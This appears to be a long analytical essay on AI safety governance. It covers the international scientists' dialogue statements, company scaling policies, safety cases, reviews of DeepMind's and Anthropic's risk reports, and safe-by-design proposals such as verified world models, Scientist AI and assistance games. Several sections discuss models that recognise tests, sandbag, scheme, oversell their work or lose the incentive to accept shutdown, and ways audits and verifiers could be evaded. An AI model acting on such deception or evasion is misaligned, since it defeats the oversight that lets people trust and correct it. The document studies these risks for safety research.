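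The framework is based on what Zhou calls the "45-degree law". On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a developer should stay on the diagonal, so that safety improves as fast as capability. This is closer to an explicit principle of proportionality than anything in the Venice text. It also happens to resemble the equal-loss rule, which is a 45-degree line on a logarithmic plot of harm against the improbability of an accident. But Zhou's chart has capability where the rule has harm, and a small gain in capability could bring a very large increase in possible harm. Until someone defines units for capability and safety, the law is best understood as a slogan about priorities.

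According to Concordia AI, the laboratory evaluated 18 leading models against the framework's early-warning indicators and red lines in a companion technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The report sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy green models routinely while monitoring them. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers must suspend development or deployment of red models.

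No model was in the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most were yellow for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow for self-replication or deception, and the rest were green. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

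The self-replication result seems to conflict with the Fudan group's conclusion, published months earlier, that existing systems had already crossed that red line. The two groups either drew the line in different places or tested for different things, and a developer could choose whichever approach suited it. The cyber result dates from July 2025, and by the following April the London participants were treating AI-enabled cyberattacks as an imminent threat. A green result evidently goes out of date quickly, which is a good argument for the regular testing that the Venice signatories wanted.

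### Company scaling policies

Companies had been using capability thresholds for a year before the Venice meeting. A responsible scaling policy, or frontier safety policy, is a company's published promise to apply stricter safeguards once its models reach stated levels of capability. The Venice signatories called these policies a "patchwork" and presented their own scheme as a way to harmonise them. Sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, none of them Chinese, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says Chinese developers and researchers have begun to adapt some governance measures from abroad, and the Shanghai framework fits that description.

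The policies share the basic structure of the Venice scheme, and every policy METR studied for its original August 2024 report used capability thresholds. They differ from the scheme in who decides, because under a company policy the developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the policy afterwards.

Anthropic's reversal shows how much that last power matters. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

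A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. But this is also the strongest argument for the Venice scheme, in which states impose the same duty on every developer within their borders and then try to align their rules. If a company may drop a threshold when competition makes it expensive to keep, the threshold gives little assurance in the situation it was meant for.

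### The London statement

The London participants met two months after Anthropic's change and asked for binding thresholds. Governments and developers would jointly set levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release. They would fix these levels in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. The statement doesn't define the compact, which could be a treaty between states or an agreement between a government and its companies. The Chinese translation uses a word for "contract", which doesn't settle the question. Letting developers help set the thresholds also risks the conflict of interest that the Oxford Martin experts described.

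For biology, the participants again proposed tiers that make precautions proportionate to risk, though they did not use the word "proportionality". The tiers are modelled on biosafety levels, the containment rules that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Authorities would get early access to systems that might greatly help someone misuse biology, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone.

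The requirements for developers above the threshold changed a great deal between Venice and London. The London participants asked developers to test, to hold back the release while others evaluate the risk and repair weaknesses, and to control who gets access, but not to provide a safety case or any guarantee about the AI system itself. They also expected much less certainty. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they recommended removing dangerous biological material from the training data, and claimed only that this "may meaningfully slow proliferation". Formal verification appears once, in a list of ways to make digital infrastructure more resilient, next to replacing old systems and translating code into memory-safe languages. Its purpose there is to protect other software from attackers who use AI, whereas the Beijing participants had treated mathematical proof as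 a way to show that an AI system was safe.

Neither the statement nor Tsinghua IIIS's account of the meeting explains this change, so any explanation is interpretation. Timing was probably a major factor. On 7 April 2026, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security vulnerabilities (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London participants wrote that frontier systems could already do this in every major operating system and browser, and that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. A government could arrange a delay in that time, whereas nobody was going to develop a science of quantitative safety guarantees so quickly.

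A guarantee is also less useful against this kind of threat. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it, so a model proven to lack that skill would be of little use to defenders. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws. The safety of the eventual release then depends largely on how secure the world's software is, and the developer can prove very little about that. This explains the emphasis on delay better than the complete omission of guarantees, since the participants could still have asked developers for a safety case arguing that their access controls would keep attackers out.

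Politics may have played a part, since the American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear criminals and terrorists who use AI, and can act against them without first agreeing on how to inspect each other's laboratories. The agreement still has limits. The London participants wanted "validated defenders" to receive dangerous models early but did not specify who would validate them. Dong, writing about Mythos that August, complained that selective access depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records, and that the standards behind it come mostly from American institutions judging American products.

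The scientists described their cyber measures as "necessary but not sufficient" and as illustrative steps, and they were writing mainly about misuse, so the measures don't show that they had given up on guarantees. They added no new requirement on loss of control, so the Venice safety case remains the most demanding requirement in the dialogues' statements for a developer whose model passes a threshold.

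## The high-confidence safety case

The Venice signatories argue that developers of the most capable models should have to submit a high-confidence safety case. Testing can alert people to risks, they say, but it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which is not enough to support a safety guarantee. They describe such safety cases as common practice in other safety-critical fields.

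Even much better tests would only record what a model did in the situations someone thought to try, and the signatories wanted developers to show that the *design* of their system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw the same distinction for aircraft in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in the argument.

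### Two wordings of the demand

The two published versions of the statement define the safety case differently. In AGORA's copy of the IDAIS text, it is "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In the version Gardels printed, the developer must demonstrate that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

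AGORA's wording requires numbers but doesn't specify which quantity the developer should calculate or how small it has to be. The analysis has to convince scientists, which is hard when leading researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. This standard is also awkward for a regulator to apply, since nobody has the authority to declare that the scientific community is convinced. A developer would probably have to disclose a lot, because scientists are unlikely to accept an analysis they can't check.

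Gardels's version refers to a probability of harm but doesn't require a calculation, so a developer could argue in words that the probability is low. "Explainable" could describe the demonstration, in which case the developer mainly has to write clearly. Read literally, though, the phrase describes how the design achieves safety, so people would have to understand how the system works. No developer of a large language model could currently meet that requirement. The literal reading better fits the signatories' worry about coarse-grained understanding, but the sentence is too loose to establish which reading is intended.

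Neither wording quite matches engineering practice. Feakins and colleagues quote a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", which doesn't mention numbers, and they note that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments. AGORA's version is therefore stricter than the practice it refers to.

### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), published a month after the Venice statement, divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. A developer who follows a checklist or runs the best available tests must also explain why doing so makes the outcome safe.

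In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This limit is 10,000 times stricter than the equal-loss rule would set for an accident of that size if society accepted one expected death a year. Showing from experience alone that a system meets it would take about 30 million accident-free years. Buhl and colleagues instead argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and they break this claim down into capability red lines, citing the Beijing statement. They don't suggest that the sketch would be adequate for a real system.

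Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through a case about cyberattacks in more detail. They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits it into a claim about familiar kinds of attack and a claim about new ones.
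2. For familiar attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways to do harm. One is that the system helps a technically trained non-expert to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
3. The developer replaces this claim with one that it can test, for example that the system does badly on a set of hacking exercises.
4. The evidence is a score no higher than the apprentices' score.

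The notation requires the developer to write down the assumption behind each step as a "side-claim". The first step depends on the list of risks being complete, and the third depends on the exercises resembling real attacks. The developer also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Much of the value of a safety case comes from these two features, because a test report can leave out its assumptions without anyone noticing.

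Safety cases come from industries where following the rules had failed to prevent accidents. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues describe how accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport to doubt that complying with fixed design rules made anyone think hard about safety. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations in 1992, and the practice also spread to aviation, railways, defence and self-driving cars.

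Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and review. Engineers call the worst of them "paper safety", meaning documents that people write to approve a decision they have already made.

### What the Venice signatories added

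Under the Venice statement, the safety case for a sufficiently advanced system would have to cover the developer's organisation as well as the model, including staff incentives and who is accountable for what. The signatories suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, similar to the duties of doctors and lawyers. This duty would give them a reason to object to a weak safety case even when the company wanted to release the model.

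This is closer to established safety engineering than much of the later work on AI is. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for treating organisational culture as relevant mainly to weak systems, and argue that it probably matters more as systems become more capable. They also want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system, whereas AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a model.

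The signatories wanted automated checks to confirm, while the model is running, that the assumptions of its safety case still hold. They also wanted the model to shut down safely if someone used it outside the setting the case covers. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for instance, the case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once users exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring how much users have improved at getting results from the model.

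Assumptions sometimes fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen what a model is asked and what it answers. The company had overlooked the gap and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A run-time check on the assumption that the classifiers had no gaps might have caught the problem much sooner.

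### What a clean test record is worth

Under the 3/*n* rule, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million. In practice, the developer would probably repair the model after a failure. The repaired model is a different model, so strictly speaking the count would restart from zero.

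The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it can fail no more than about once in 28 million uses.

If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows a thousand failures daily. That may be fine if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a usable recipe for a pathogen. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three billion trials without a failure, or about three days of ordinary use. Public use can therefore produce a much larger test record in a week than most developers could before release. But the Venice signatories wanted the evidence before deployment, and the record from public use is useful only if somebody notices the failures.

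These numbers are optimistic because they assume the trials are independent. If a developer writes 3,000 scenarios and uses a program to rephrase each one a thousand times, the test set has three million trials. But if the model's behaviour depends on the scenario and not on the phrasing, only 3,000 of those trials are independent, and the bound is one failure in a thousand. Most test sets are probably between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where.

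The trials also have to represent real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests never covered, the clean record puts no limit on how often the model fails on those requests. Its overall failure rate could be close to 1% however many tests the developer ran. Users also keep coming up with new tasks, which the tests may not have covered.

Both assumptions fail most badly if a model can tell that it is being tested, since all of its real use may then differ from the tests in the one respect that matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous goal and would hide it whenever it recognised a test. If the model always recognises tests, it will pass every one whether or not it is dangerous, so after three million clean trials the chance that it is dangerous is still 1%. The record would be evidence of safety only if a dangerous model were less likely than a safe one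 to produce it.

An AI system might deceive its testers by behaving differently during an evaluation, a problem nuclear engineers don't have with reactors. Engineers have usually written safety cases separately from security cases, which cover threats from an intelligent adversary. A safety case for an AI system that might deceive its testers also has to serve as a security case. Feakins and colleagues note that moving from safety cases to security cases brings its own practical difficulties.

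### Arguments that a model is incapable

The most developed safety cases for frontier AI make an "inability argument", which claims that a model is too weak to cause a given harm even without any safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard form. A red team identifies ways in which users or the model itself could cause disaster. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier than causing the disaster, so a model that fails them couldn't cause the disaster either. The developer tries to train the model to do these tasks, and the model still fails.

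This extra training partly addresses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model may be able to feign incompetence when asked to do a task, but doing so is presumably harder when training rewards success directly. The argument still assumes that such training reliably brings out hidden abilities, that the red team is about as inventive as the model's users, and that the model won't gain the missing abilities after release.

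Inability arguments fit the Venice demand poorly because their main evidence is the kind of testing that the signatories called too coarse for guarantees. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize such cases for presenting a system as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. The timing is also a problem, because the Venice statement requires a safety case once a model passes an early-warning threshold, when its developer has already found worrying capabilities. The developer could still argue that the model can't cross the red line, but with less and less margin.

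Google DeepMind published the best-known real example in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. This argument is attractive because the company doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals, which nobody knows how to do.

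*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review on which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months. They praised the case as unusually explicit but found serious gaps. The case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It also doesn't make clear whether "internal deployment" means deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

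They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved concealment. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and because both events were accidents, they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would escape attention. But the CrowdStrike crash does show that one privileged change can do enormous damage before anyone stops it, which undermines the premise in a way that better tests of stealth can't fix.

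The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on the company's tests, but only weak evidence that it would lack these abilities in real use. The case contained no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. In their view, black-box tests alone can't support a decision with such high stakes, which is essentially the Venice argument.

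### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the longest series of arguments about its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), addresses the risk that a model's own actions contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Sam Bowman had signed the Venice statement a year earlier. The report concludes that the risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". This is a claim about the probability of harm, as Gardels's version of the statement requires, but not the quantitative conclusion that AGORA's version seems to call for.

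In February 2026 Anthropic published a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with nearly the same verdict. It examines eight ways in which the model could do such damage, including weakening safety research and planting hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit. It also makes four general claims:

- Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
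- The company's assessment found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment.
- Limits on its ability to plan and to reason secretly, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful action very difficult.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an unredacted version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with every claim except the third, about which it is uncertain. The exception matters because finding no evidence of dangerous goals is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden them. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It also noticed that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.

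METR's other major objection was that the report gives little evidence of what Opus 4.6 can't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would catch worrying new abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers several kinds of catastrophe. In it, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone,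 but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

In both reviews, the experts accepted the verdict partly because of evidence from after the release. Using such evidence to judge a model is sensible, but it doesn't meet the Venice statement's demand for a case strong enough to justify the release before it happens. It also works only for risks that would appear within a few weeks of use.

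The verdicts have since become less reassuring. A spring 2026 assessment by Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times. In the August report, the company was also less confident about automated research, because models had reached the top of the best task-based tests, which now give little support to an argument that the models lack the ability.

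### Whether anyone can give a credible number

Safety cases contain many claims, and small doubts about each add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for a small piece of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument for this claim has seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent and each holds with probability *p*, the whole argument holds with probability *p*^7, so 95% confidence in the claim requires *p* to be about 99.3%. The full safety case has many more parts, so the requirement for each would be stricter.

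Even 95% confidence would be far too low for a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk itself. If an argument that the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is met has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 per year if it were wrong, the overall risk is about 500 times the target.

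This way of combining doubts is probably too pessimistic, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Each extra claim lowers the total confidence, even if it makes the reasoning more careful. A developer can also offer two arguments for the same conclusion. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But arguments that both rely on the model behaving honestly during tests would tend to fail together.

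New kinds of harm are a harder problem, because a developer can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new attacks after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and withdrawing the model if necessary. They left numbers out of their top-level objective because a number would make the method look more rigorous than it is.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues found a circularity in this solution. Monitoring might miss some attacks, so the developer has to assess that risk. But this requires knowing how likely and how harmful the missed attacks would be, which the developer doesn't know. They suggest relying more on resilience, the argument that society could absorb an unexpected attack. That could work for many cyberattacks but not for harms from which there is no recovery.

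Feakins and colleagues consider the extreme case in which human extinction counts as infinitely severe. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk. They turn to a principle from British safety law, under which a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This helps with ordinary hazards, since the company can show what it did and what else it considered. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing its probability is disproportionate, and the company may never stop. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or set a tolerable probability, so the argument again depends on numbers.

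Barrett, Fox and colleagues roughly take the more modest view that trying to estimate the numbers improves a safety case even if the result isn't credible. Their attempt showed which doubts mattered most and therefore which a developer should investigate first. They used language models in place of a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. They also suggest making weaker claims. A developer that can't show that its model poses no cyber risk may be able to show that the chance of losses above a stated amount is below a stated percentage.

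These replies justify writing safety cases, but not calling the current ones high-confidence. The Venice signatories would probably agree, since they wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist and that researchers should develop and validate it before such systems arrive. On that view, developers who lack a method for producing a credible number have reason to wait rather than lower the standard. Waiting could mean a moratorium, which Russell was willing to accept but companies mostly are not.

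Some researchers instead want to change the systems so that credible numbers become possible. The British research agency ARIA was funding work on this when the signatories met in Venice. Its programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), treats "AI with quantitative safety guarantees" as an unproven approach and aims to demonstrate it in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

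## Safe-by-design systems

In July 2025 the Shanghai signatories asked for more research on systems that are safe by design. Developers would build such a system so that its safety follows from how it works, instead of adding safeguards after training. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who had signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, had already recommended safe-by-design systems with provable guarantees at a forum in July 2024, according to Concordia AI. She was worried that deliberate attacks easily defeat existing safety methods, while the Shanghai signatories were more worried about deception by the systems themselves.

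### What the Shanghai statement asks for

The statement *Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems to Safeguard Human Flourishing* warns that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and claims that some present systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". As Concordia AI notes, the earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future.

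The word "propensity" makes this a strong claim, because it means a tendency to do something that nobody asked for. The Fudan experiments showed that a system can copy itself when researchers tell it to, which is a capability. The signatories did not claim that any system had escaped or that most systems behave this way. A system can undermine a control without defeating it.

According to IDAIS, the statement supports the claim with several examples and case studies. Such evidence comes largely from scenarios that researchers construct, so it is a poor guide to how often models deceive people in ordinary use, though better evidence that the tendency exists. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, published by MIRI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects similar findings. It also describes a more mundane pattern in which models regularly oversell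 their work and play down problems, which makes their reports about themselves less reliable.

The organisers summarise three requests:

1. Developers of advanced models should have to provide safety assurance, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after deployment.
2. The international community should set verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate standards and verification.
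3. Researchers should develop safer ways of building AI, including safe-by-design systems.

The red lines in the second request concern actions, whereas most of the Beijing red lines concerned abilities. The first request is in tension with the statement's own evidence, because it relies on evaluations and red-teaming, which a deceptive system undermines. The signatories probably meant these methods for developers' existing systems and safe-by-design research for later ones.

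The organisers describe safe-by-design systems as "designed to be safe from their inception". This description covers when developers should consider safety, but not how confident they should be that a system is safe. It mentions neither probability nor proof, so a company that filtered its training data carefully could arguably call the result safe by design. At least one signatory seems to have wanted stronger assurance. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Andrew Yao's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. An algorithm designer can prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list, but nobody can prove anything comparable about what a large language model will write.

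### From deception to design

Behavioural tests are unreliable if a system behaves well only when it recognises them, and this problem became more pressing after the Shanghai meeting. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) reports that the second International AI Safety Report, released in February 2026, found existing safety mechanisms insufficient, partly because models can recognise tests and conceal their capabilities. Later that week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. One outside evaluator doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment because the model was so good at telling evaluations from real use.

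A developer in this position needs evidence that would hold even if the system behaved deceptively. Some design features provide such evidence. For example, a computer with no network hardware can't send an email, whatever software it runs, and an inspector can confirm that the hardware is missing without relying on the software. Safe-by-design researchers hope to find similar features for systems that are still useful.

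Developers could respond to deception without redesigning their systems. Auditors could check a random sample of real work, chosen afterwards so that the system can't tell which tasks will be checked. Suppose they check 1% of tasks and recognise misconduct whenever they see it. A system that misbehaves 300 times then has about a 5% chance of escaping notice (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), but one that misbehaves once, at a moment when it can do lasting damage, has a 99% chance. Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings, or assume that it is deceptive and restrict what it can access. Both are worth doing, but they probably help more with today's systems than with much more capable ones. The case for redesign is therefore strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe in a single act.

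"Design" also has to mean more than a training method. If a developer trains a model to be honest, someone still has to check whether the training worked, and testing the model's behaviour raises the original problem again.

Signatories and their institutions are pursuing at least four approaches, which would guarantee quite different things.

| Approach | What it would guarantee | What has to be true |
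|---|---|---|
| World model, specification and verifier | A stated harm has at most a stated probability | The model of the world leaves out nothing important, and the specification captures the harm |
| Scientist AI | A limit on the chance that a proposed action does harm | An accurate theory of the situation is among those the system considers |
| Assistance games | The system has a reason to accept correction | It remains unsure what people want, and people's choices are informative |
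| SafeWork-V1 | A piece of generated code meets its specification | The specification asks for the right thing |

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the most ambitious of these programmes in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark of MIT, who are all on the Shanghai list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The programme has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

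For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations for power flow and ranges for demand, weather and equipment faults. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within 1% of 50 hertz. The verifier would then try to show that, across everything the world model allows, the chance of leaving that band in a given year is at most some small number ε.

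The guarantee applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model describes it accurately. If there is a probability δ that the model omits something important, the real chance of failure can be as high as about ε + δ, so δ may matter far more than ε. The same is true of the calculated risks in a safety case. Engineers can partly compensate by watching for signs that the grid has departed from the model and switching to a simpler controller when it does.

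The approach has an advantage against deception because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is hard. An untrusted AI system could design the controller and write the proof, and a small, well-understood program could check every step. If the checker is sound, a dishonest system can't get a false theorem past it. The system could still try to influence which theorem people ask it to prove, for example by proposing a specification with a gap, so people have to keep control of the specification and the world model.

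Dalrymple and colleagues allow for guarantees of different strengths. Their options for world models range from a simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models that human experts have audited, to a model proved faithful to basic physics, and the weaker options are easier to build but support weaker claims.

The components exist separately, on a small scale. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that a network gives the right advice throughout a defined range of positions and speeds. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write the range of situations they face as a set of inequalities. No developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose model.

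### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's approach is to remove the system's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. A month before the Shanghai meeting, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build the Scientist AI.

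Developers would not train the Scientist AI to imitate or please people. Bengio considers these training goals the main sources of deception and self-preservation in current models. Developers could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a limit.

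An average over theories isn't safe enough. If 99% of the weight is on theories that predict no harm from an action, the average estimate of harm is low even when the remaining theory is the true one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In one version, the system gives the true theory a weight *w* before it sees any data. Misleading evidence can lower this weight for a while, but the probability that it *ever* falls below *δw* is at most *δ*.

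Suppose *w* is 1 in 1,000 and the developer accepts a 1% chance of error. Then, with 99% probability, the true theory's weight never falls below 1 in 100,000. A guardrail that blocks an action whenever any theory with at least that weight predicts too much risk will therefore take the true theory into account. At most 100,000 theories can have that much weight at once, because the weights add up to one.

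This guarantee holds even if the system hasn't settled on the right theory, but only if the true theory is on the list from the beginning, and every theory of human society is at best an approximation. The developer also has to define harm, and the system has to calculate the weights accurately, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. The system can also be too cautious, since a single far-fetched theory with a weight of 1 in 100,000 can block a useful action. Raising the cut-off makes the agent more useful but weakens the guarantee.

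It's also unclear how long a powerful predictor would remain non-agentic in practice. A user could create something close to an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The guardrail would therefore need protection from misuse by its users as well as from the agent it supervises.

The published work so far is mostly theory and a research plan. The 2024 paper tested its guardrails on a toy problem, a slot machine on which some choices cause an explosion. This is much simpler than checking the actions of a software agent with access to a company's computers.

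### Russell's assistance games

Russell's approach keeps the system's ability to act but changes its objective. In an assistance game, the machine's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what the person does. CHAI uses the term "provably beneficial" AI for this sort of system. Russell (2023) told a US Senate committee that nobody yet understood how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI would remain safe. An assistance game gives a precise reason why a machine might let people switch it off, but it doesn't offer that certainty.

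The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Dylan Hadfield-Menell later signed the Oxford and Beijing statements. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits, and the user allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 7. A machine that maximizes expected value for the user will therefore leave the decision to the user, and has no reason to disable the off switch.

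Now suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below about 46%. But if the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, it should defer only if the user errs less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99.9%, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. A machine therefore has less reason to accept correction as it learns more about its user.

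This is fine if the machine's confidence is justified, since an accurate machine does more good by ignoring a careless user, but it is dangerous if the machine is confident and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that developers' mistakes in setting up the machine's beliefs or possible goals can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. If the user's true preferences aren't among the possibilities the machine considers, more observation can make it more confident in a wrong answer.

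Human preferences also differ, change and conflict, so a machine serving millions of people would need some rule for trading them off, which the off-switch result doesn't provide.

Researchers have started to build larger assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they wanted. People needed fewer actions with its help. The experiment shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. It is a weak test of the safety argument, since the assistant had nothing to gain from resisting its user and its mistakes could not hurt anyone.

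### Verified code at the Shanghai AI Laboratory

SafeWork-V1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced the same week as the dialogue, has a much narrower aim. Its subtitle is "Towards Formally Verifiable AI", but according to Concordia AI, the proofs cover the code that an AI agent writes, not the agent itself.

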